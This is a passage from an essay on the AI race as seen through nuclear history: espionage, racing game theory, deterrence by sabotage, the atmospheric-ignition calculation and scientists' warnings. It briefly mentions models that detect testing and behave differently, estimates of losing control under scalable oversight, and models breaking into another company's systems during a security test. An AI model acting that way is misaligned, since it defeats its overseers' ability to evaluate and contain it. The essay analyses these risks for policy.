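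Later information corrected Soviet mistakes. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which the uranium was mixed evenly with another material, and concluded that these would need enriched uranium, which they could not make. In March 1943 a spy, probably the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, revealed that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium for a bomb. Fuchs moved to Los Alamos in 1944. He and David Greenglass, a machinist there, passed on the method for squeezing a ball of plutonium with shaped explosives. By October 1945, three months after the first test, the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the bomb.

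Secrecy also revealed information. In 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists had disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the US government published an official account of the project, then removed a sentence from a later edition about a problem that can shut down a reactor. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned that the problem was important. The bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone the most useful secret, which was that a bomb could work.

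The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted four years. Groves had predicted that it might last up to 20. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one or two years, so perfect secrecy might have extended the monopoly to five or six. Most of the delay came from finding uranium, which was scarce in the Soviet Union, and building the reactors and chemical plants, work that spies could not do for them.

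The monopoly was also less decisive than the race argument requires. The bomb helped end the war with Japan, which was already losing. It did not stop the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments on eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948. The United States had few bombs in those years, and its leaders were unwilling to start another war to use their advantage. The American lead in fusion weapons was even shorter. The United States tested its first fusion bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union first tested a weapon using fusion in 1953, though most of the energy in that test came from fission.

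### Ord's argument about safety research

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, concludes from the spying on the Manhattan Project that people must work on AI control and safety at the same time as capability. Some people have proposed making AI more powerful first and working out how to control it shortly before it reaches general intelligence. Under this plan, the developer needs enough of a lead to stop and do the safety work before rivals catch up. Ord estimates that even with security as good as that of Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak between two months and two years after each breakthrough. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving almost no time for safety work.

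He concedes that the Soviet success may have depended on unusual conditions, such as a large supply of idealistic recruits. But he guesses that spying will remain effective, and he suggests that a belief in open technology could now motivate leaks as communism did then.

A more serious difficulty is that Ord's inference depends on rivals being able to act quickly on what they steal. Ideas leaked from the Manhattan Project within months, but its lead lasted four years. For AI, the nearest equivalent of uranium and reactors is computer chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. An American company might therefore keep some of its lead even if its secrets were stolen.

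On the other hand, a thief who copies a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters) gets the finished product, whereas Fuchs could pass on only instructions for building a bomb. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. Even if such thefts are rare, Ord's practical conclusion seems right, because doing safety work early is a small sacrifice compared with discovering too late that the lead has gone.

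### Three months, or perhaps seven

Outsiders can measure China's progress in AI far better than the Allies could measure Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb, because several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Anyone can download these "open-weight" models and test them against the best closed models, which are available only through their developers' own services.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on a capabilities index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it had grown by December because no better open-weight model had come out.

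Other estimates of the gap are longer. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six or seven months before on cybersecurity. Earlier in the year, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for previous models. Zvi Mowshowitz thought Kimi K3 was at least four months behind and more likely six, and warned in *On Kimi K3* that it probably does better on benchmarks than in practical work.

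All these gaps are much shorter than four years, and they fall within the range of Ord's estimate for leaks. But they leave out unreleased models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a Chinese company could also be holding back a model better than Kimi. If AI speeds up AI research, a three-month gap in 2027 could also represent as much progress as a one-year gap did before.

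Some of the catching up comes from distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. Mowshowitz judges that distillation from Claude is clearly part of the explanation for Kimi K3, though nowhere near all of it. This kind of copying has no real counterpart in the 1940s. Moscow needed a spy to learn about plutonium, but a company that sells access to a model provides its answers to every customer, including those who may want to copy it.

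Publishing its work is also odd for a contestant in a race for dominance. Moonshot may simply be a business that gives away its weights to win users. Or it may have little to lose because it is behind. Ord offers the second explanation for why the Soviet bomb programme, which operated in Moscow itself, was lax about secrecy. A physicist who got lost on his first visit asked some local children for directions, and one of them said the place was over the fence, where they were making the atomic bomb.

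### Nobody has found the finish line

The difficulty of defining AGI, discussed earlier, matters even more in a race, because someone has to be able to win. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage only if its military power jumped suddenly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual rise or interfere before it was complete. The technology would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that nuclear-armed states could no longer threaten to retaliate.

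Progress in 2026 looked gradual. In September, OpenAI hailed GPT-6 Astra as the start of the AGI era. Seven weeks later, by 23 October, Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with it on Epoch's index of general capabilities, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. By 11 November, Anthropic had set a new record with Claude Fable 5.2, so if OpenAI did cross a finish line in September, it gained no lasting lead.

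*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments would fight to lock everyone else out of AGI if it were a single powerful oracle and army. If it is more like "intelligence on tap", an input that people combine with tools and local knowledge in thousands of different processes, then getting it first matters much less. Believers in a decisive advantage can answer that they expect it to come after AGI, when AI takes over AI research and each generation builds a better one. METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's work makes that more plausible, but it does not show that one laboratory would pull away from all the others.

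### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

In the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024) makes the best-known case for running the race as a government project. In the chapter *IV. The Project* he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Leading companies might "voluntarily" merge their efforts under defence contracts rather than be nationalised, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. He is mainly predicting a government project, but he also argues that it is the only sane option.

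He first argues that China can steal American model weights and methods almost at will, and that no private company can defend itself against a major state without help from the intelligence agencies. Researchers would need strict vetting and constant monitoring. He may underestimate the difficulty of setting up a national project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, warns that one would not be easy to establish or secure.

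Aschenbrenner also asks who should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and he trusts courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders more than he trusts a company's board. On safety, he argues that competing companies can't stop for three months over a worrying test result without falling behind. A single project with a clear lead could slow down at the critical moment and use some of that lead to solve the problem, which is partly why he wants to move fast.

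This is a better argument than simply wanting to beat China, but it depends heavily on the size of the lead. A project that was three months ahead would use up its whole lead with one three-month delay. Aschenbrenner would reply that better security would lengthen the lead. It probably would, but chips and talent matter as well, and rivals can use distillation without stealing secrets.

### The Manhattan trap and the suicide race

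Katzke and Futerman accept Aschenbrenner's main assumptions but argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and want above all to survive, then an American project would threaten China's survival. China could keep pace by spying on the project, but if it could not spy, it would have a reason to attack the data centres before the project was complete. Concentrating the work at one guarded site makes spying harder but makes the project easier to destroy in a single attack.

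They consider three ways out of this dilemma and reject each. If China did not understand what superintelligence means, it would not be racing, and America would have no reason to race. America could try to hide the project, but its buildings, power use and supply chains would be hard to conceal. China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. In a war game they cite, players who had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

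Success would bring further dangers. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in ability, which would leave them very little time to develop controls. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over China. Aschenbrenner relies on constitutional checks to restrain a government with superintelligence, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that those checks could survive it.

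Katzke and Futerman use a simple game to answer the objection that, even if all this is true, the race is inevitable because each side will race if it expects the other to. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for the state whose choice is on the left.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

Each side does better to race if its rival races (1 against 0) and to hold back if its rival holds back (10 against 2). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does.

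If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so the state needs very little trust in its rival. But this result depends on mutual restraint being worth 10. If it were worth only 3, *p* would have to be above one half. If it were worth less than the 2 that a lone winner gets, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and racing would always be better. The two sides of the debate therefore disagree mainly about how good winning would be. Aschenbrenner thinks an American victory could go well, while Katzke and Futerman think that winning is itself close to a disaster.

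The physicist Max Tegmark goes further and calls the contest a "suicide race", in which everyone loses if anyone finishes. The winner's 2 then becomes a 0, and so does each side's 1 when both race, so neither side gains by racing, even if its rival races. This conclusion depends on the claim that nobody could control the result. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and they give an example in which a state that accepts a serious risk still races. The state sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the state abstains, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. A treaty that cut the chance of China building one below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

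They therefore propose an agreement that each side can verify. They think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That is doubtful, because the companies that train frontier models use the same chips and often the same models to serve ordinary customers. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

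### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a different way of avoiding the race, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name comes from the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacked because the other could still destroy it in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt formerly ran Google.

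In this argument, if one state began a project to build superintelligence before anyone else, its rivals would see that they were in danger either way, because the state could dominate them if it succeeded or lose control of the system if it failed. They would find out about the project through espionage and threaten to disable it. They might start with cyberattacks on the training and, if these failed, go on to physical attacks on data centres. A state that expected this response would not start the project. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains that keeping such a standoff stable would require clear rules for escalation, openness about AI infrastructure, and data centres built away from cities.

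Deterrence of this kind works only if states can see what their rivals are doing. According to the Longterm Wiki, critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the RAND Corporation, among others, doubt that they can. A state can photograph a data centre from space, but the building looks the same whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to train a dangerous model. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models needed relatively little computing power. This makes the problem worse, because improvements in methods are harder to observe than larger data centres. A spy inside the laboratory would see more, but the knowledge needed to time a strike may also be enough to steal the work.

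The critics also object that there is no clear red line. Both sides would recognise a nuclear attack, but a bid for dominance by AI would consist of better models, more automated research and many ordinary business decisions. States would have to agree in advance which of these justified sabotage. Officials in Beijing could read the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic as the start of a bid for dominance, while officials in Washington saw a company doing well. A mistaken attack could start the war that the threat of sabotage was supposed to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would already make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

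Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that superpowers will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is better to make the threats predictable. This is a reasonable answer to people who dislike the threats, but it does less to address doubts about detection, because a state determined to sabotage a rival's project still has to know that the project exists.

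### Is it an arms race at all?

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race. She cites Matthijs Maas, who argued in 2019 that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon. The same scholars accept that there could be an arms race over military uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons.

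If they are right, one country's progress often does not harm another. A missile does not help the country it is aimed at, but a Chinese model that finds a new drug, or that an American firm can download free, may benefit both countries. The country that invents a general-purpose technology also does not necessarily gain the most from it, because much depends on how well its firms and armed forces use it. Governments could then restrict the military uses they fear most without treating every advance in ordinary software as a threat.

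Some dangers of racing would remain. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which competition is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, and extra spending on safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. Companies competing for customers can cut corners as readily as armies can. The scholars' point also doesn't rule out a contest over superintelligence, if superintelligence would bring a sudden and decisive military advantage. But people who believe in that contest need evidence of such an advantage and of a Chinese programme to obtain it. A Chinese model at the top of a coding leaderboard is evidence of neither, so it gives little support to Sacks's case against regulation.

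## The bomb scientists' warnings and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

Some people who build frontier AI accept that there is a race, and it frightens them. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement about being able to slow down AI research. In an attached comment, Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the Manhattan Project's scientists thought they might ignite the atmosphere and tested their bomb anyway. Zhao feared that competition with China would push AI developers into similar risks.

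Comparisons like this liken AI researchers to the physicists of the 1940s, who understood a terrible danger before the public did. They draw on two stories that people often get wrong, one about the calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere and one about scientists who tried to influence what governments did with their work.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy if they collide hard enough. If the bomb's heat started such reactions, and they heated the neighbouring air enough to start more, the reactions might spread around the world.

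Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, recalled the fear of igniting the atmosphere in a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan, published as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He said Robert Oppenheimer "got quite excited" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", because nitrogen nuclei repel each other so strongly. By his account, Edward Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

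Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out a fuller answer in a Los Alamos report numbered LA-602, dated August 1946. Very hot air loses energy as well as producing it. Its electrons swerve as they pass nuclei and give off radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent to it. A fire can therefore spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the air radiates it away. For each nitrogen nucleus, the average rate of gain is:

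gain = ½ × *N* × ⟨*σv*⟩ × 17.7 MeV

*N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre, *σ* is the target area one nucleus presents to another, and *v* is the speed at which they approach. The angle brackets mean an average over all collisions. The last term is the energy from one fusion, in millions of electronvolts. Dividing the energy lost to radiation by this gain gives what the three physicists called the safety factor. The fire goes out as long as this factor is above 1.

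Where they did not know a value, they deliberately chose one that made ignition more likely. They assumed that nuclei fused whenever they touched, and that every fusion released as much usable energy as the most productive likely reaction. Even so, at lower temperatures the energy losses were thousands of times greater than the gains. The safety factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, fell to about 1.6 near a temperature of 10 MeV, which is roughly 100 billion degrees and thousands of times hotter than the centre of the sun. At that temperature, each nucleus would gain about 1.3 million MeV a second and lose about 2.1 million.

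No bomb could heat enough air to the temperature at which the safety factor is only 1.6. The hot region would have to be about 57 metres in radius, or the fast particles from each fusion would escape before they could heat anything. Heating that much air would take the energy from fissioning more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium. The Trinity test in New Mexico in 1945 released the energy from fissioning little more than one kilogram. In such a large fireball, electrons would also lose energy by colliding with the radiation, which would raise the safety factor further.

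The three physicists still concluded that they could not exclude a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they thought further work "highly desirable". Their report came a year after the Trinity test, but Bethe insisted that the matter had been clear beforehand. At the test he worried only that a part he had helped design would fail. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, to relieve the tension. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, thought for a moment that it had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

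Zhao's analogy therefore fails on the point his argument depends on. The physicists had worked out that the bomb could not destroy the world, so they were not accepting a known chance of doing so because they were in a race. The 1954 hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo would support his warning better. The United States was hurrying to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and the designers expected about 6 megatons. The explosion was 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

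### Compton's three in a million

The idea that the physicists gambled comes largely from a 1959 American Weekly article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the key passage. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

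There are good reasons to doubt this. LA-602 contains no such probability. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, and he thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. The science writer Philip Ball, in Nautilus, wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of its quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The figure has also changed in the retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of the figure Buck printed.

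When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived Buck's figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Soon after the war, he had used milder words, telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported. But his reasoning was already firm. In a March 1946 article, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reprinted in 2020, he pointed out that the material around an exploding bomb is much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, so nuclear reactions must be rarer there than in stars.

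### A Compton constant for AI

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, who calls the AI contest a suicide race, and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI companies follow Compton's supposed example by calculating a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), the Guardian's report on the proposal, repeated the figure of one in three million attributed to Compton. Tegmark said it was not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". According to PC Gamer, he also thought a shared calculation by several companies would create political pressure to act, and he put the danger from highly advanced AI at 90 per cent.

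The students' paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, shows what such a calculation might look like. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to supervise or catch out another, and rated the models the way chess federations rate players. They then estimated how often people could control a much stronger system by using a chain of AI supervisors, each a little stronger than the last. For a gap of 400 rating points, at which the stronger chess player would be expected to score about ten points out of eleven, the estimated chance of losing control ranged from about 48 per cent in a debating game to 91 per cent in a war game. Nobody knows which of the games, if any, resembles the real problem.

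The ignition calculation worked because physicists knew what would have to happen for the air to burn. They could measure most of the quantities involved and use the worst plausible values for the rest, and the result was still safe. AI researchers have no agreed list of the ways in which people could lose control, and they cannot measure any equivalent of *σ* in a model. Worst-case assumptions don't help either, because assuming that a model is far more capable than its supervisors and is disposed to deceive them leads to the conclusion that control fails. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, whereas nitrogen nuclei behave the same way whether or not they are observed.

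Without a theory, people rely on opinion. The Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. When the surveyors asked another randomly chosen group how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control AI, the median was 10 per cent. The second outcome is a special case of the first and cannot be more likely, so the answers depend on the wording of the question.

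Surveys like this are useful evidence of how worried researchers are, but they do not set a limit on the danger. If a company published its staff's average guess as a "Compton constant", the guess would look like such a limit. Tegmark's proposal would do more good if companies published the reasoning behind their numbers, so that outsiders could check it for mistakes, as Bethe checked Teller's.

Even a sound calculation of the risk would not settle who may accept it. In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman worried that an underwater test might detonate the sea, and warned that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk looked "exceedingly weak". Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car.

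### What Szilard and his colleagues achieved

Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, patented it the next year and persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. After the discovery of fission, he asked physicists in America and France not to publish experiments showing whether it released the spare neutrons needed to sustain a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, in March and April 1939, and scientists in several countries alerted their governments.

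Szilard had more success in 1940. He held back his own paper on a uranium-graphite reactor and got Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons. Fermi's result might have corrected the German mistake about graphite. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to review sensitive papers before American journals printed them.

Meanwhile Szilard was trying to get a bomb programme started, because he feared that Germany would build one first. In August 1939 he helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt about the danger. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which began by providing $6,000 for experiments.

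Grace's earlier case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), examined whether Szilard was a good precedent for people who want to prevent harm from AI. She credited him with several correct predictions long before others took them seriously, but concluded that the 1934 patent did not keep the idea secret or interest the military. His later campaign kept important results out of print, and on balance it probably slowed the German project. This may have made little difference, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. The letter alerted Roosevelt, but the resulting committee does not seem to have caused the American programme to accelerate later.

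By the end of the war, several scientists wanted to restrain the programme they had helped to build. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in the desert or on a barren island before using it. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control harder. A panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, told the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

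Szilard then drafted a petition to President Truman. Seventy Chicago scientists signed the version of 17 July, which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard detailed surrender terms and refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, and General Groves held it until 1 August, when Truman was at a conference in Germany. Truman almost certainly never saw it before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August, or afterwards. Opinion at the Chicago laboratory was divided. In a poll of 150 people there that July, 15 per cent wanted the armed forces to use the bomb in the most effective way, 2 per cent did not want to use it at all, and most of the rest wanted some kind of demonstration first.

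The scientists had the most influence in 1939 and 1940, when they controlled the results and no government had committed much money. By 1945 the army owned the factories and could do without any one scientist.

### What AI researchers did in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, said that leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted to prepare for a slowdown and did not ask for one immediately.

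The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and senior researchers at Google and Meta. More than 1,200 people soon signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how far the signers disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to responding in a panic during a crisis.

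In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

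Coxon also tried to explain why people who fear AI keep building it. In posts quoted more fully in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger. He said people at Anthropic understood it but expected nobody else to act responsibly, so they thought they had to get there first. Szilard reasoned much the same way about Germany in 1939.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, grew up in Los Alamos. On 22 November, two days after an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Wang posted an essay on X warning that superintelligence was arriving. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes his claim that many physicists would call the discovery of the atomic bomb "a homework problem compared to the Riemann Hypothesis". He concluded that AI was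 now intelligent enough to surpass people in every field. He described the remaining gaps as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

The bomb fits that argument poorly, because most of the Manhattan Project's money went on what Wang might call plumbing. Those last gaps could therefore take longer to close than he suggests, although AI research needs fewer new factories than separating uranium did. Wang's warning about control doesn't depend on the comparison. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits, and he criticised colleagues who treated superintelligence as inevitable.

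On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had informed the US government, consulted it on what to disclose, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

This looks like a more successful version of what Szilard attempted in 1939, since both companies that made the discovery agreed to withhold it. A third laboratory could still make the discovery and publish it, as Joliot-Curie did, and the companies note that others can do this research. By announcing that the weaknesses exist, they have also told rivals that the search is worthwhile, just as Hiroshima revealed that a bomb could work. But they had a reason to speak that Szilard lacked. Other encryption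 methods do not share these weaknesses, and people will not go to the trouble of switching without a warning. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* cites Axios's observation that such warnings must avoid both causing panic and helping attackers. Secrecy also means the public must take the companies' word for how serious the problem is.

### Are they the new Szilards?

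Many AI researchers own part of the company they are warning about, unlike the scientists who signed the 1945 petition, although Szilard did argue with the army over payment for his patents. Coxon had less to gain. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares had vested. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared what the pressure to win would lead it to do later. His resignation is therefore better evidence of his sincerity than of any wrongdoing.

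AI researchers can also speak far more freely than the bomb scientists could. Szilard's petition was secret and went no further than a general. Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, and on the day of Wang's essay, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. But AI researchers are still bound by confidentiality agreements and have careers to protect, and Coxon says that executives who sound measured in public admit their fears in private.

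The comparison is weakest for the people in charge of AI development. Franck and Szilard could only advise a government that had already decided to build the bomb, whereas Amodei runs a company that decides which models to train, and Wang leads Meta's AI work. They have much more in common with Groves than with the petitioners, except that they compete with one another and each can say that stopping alone would give someone else the lead. Unlike Szilard, they could still slow their own work or offer to stop if their rivals did.

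A sceptic can therefore read the warnings as self-serving, because saying that a product may become powerful enough to kill everyone also tells investors that it is powerful. Huxiu's *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026) makes a similar point to Tooze's, that regulation could protect the largest companies' market position. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that Wang never says whether Meta is on the "default path" he criticises.

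The other reading is that the builders are frightened because they see the evidence first. Huxiu also accepts that the signers have seen abilities grow faster than people can check and repair them. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test. That evidence does not depend on anyone's motives. A financial interest does not make a warning false, just as Teller's enthusiasm for hydrogen bombs did not make his question about igniting the air foolish.

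Both readings are probably right about some of the people involved. The sacrifices people make are a better guide to which reading fits them than the statements they sign. *Pacing the Frontier* committed no company to slow down, so executives gave up little by signing it. Coxon gave up a job and the shares he would have received two months later. Wang says that Meta delayed a model called Muse for months to make it safer. If so, the delay is better evidence of his concern than the essay is.

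## International control of the atom as a model for AI

*Pacing the Frontier*, which AI researchers signed in July 2026, calls on governments to work out together how to slow AI development if they ever have to. After Hiroshima, many atomic scientists wanted an international authority to control atomic energy, and in 1946 the United States formally proposed one, but the negotiations failed. Governments later built a weaker system, in which inspectors check civilian nuclear plants and most countries promise not to make nuclear weapons. People who want international control of AI borrow from both the 1946 plan and the later system.

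### The plan to own the uranium

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) begins its account in 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made a good impression, but Roosevelt mainly saw him as a possible security risk.

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which gave the detailed work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a government power company, chaired them, and Robert Oppenheimer was the only physicist. In a little over seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They unanimously rejected the obvious solution,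 which was to outlaw atomic weapons and send inspectors to catch cheats.

Making reactor fuel involves much of the same work as making a bomb, so an inspector watching a plant could not tell what its owners intended. A single plant for separating uranium by pumping it through barriers would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Able scientists would not want such dreary work. Inspectors also could not search effectively for a factory if they had never heard of the principle it worked on.

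The consultants proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, should own the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work itself. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because anyone else who ran a uranium separation plant would be breaking the rules, whatever their reasons. The authority would also do its own research, to stay ahead of anyone trying to evade it. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

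International control depended on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can help to make explosive material, but only with a good deal of uranium to start the process. An authority that controlled the uranium could therefore let people share the science.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it much tougher. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech of 14 June to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch wanted violators punished swiftly, with no country able to veto the punishment. He argued that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. He also left more of the mining and refining to private companies. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the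 system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and the great powers would keep their vetoes. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it. The commission stopped work in 1949, and the UN dissolved it in 1952.

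### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch's plan would have failed even with better diplomacy, because it faced several other obstacles. The veto, which Baruch insisted on abolishing, hardly mattered in practice, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could threaten war with or without a vote. People sometimes blame his demand for the plan's failure, and according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, some delegates at the time privately called it unrealistic.

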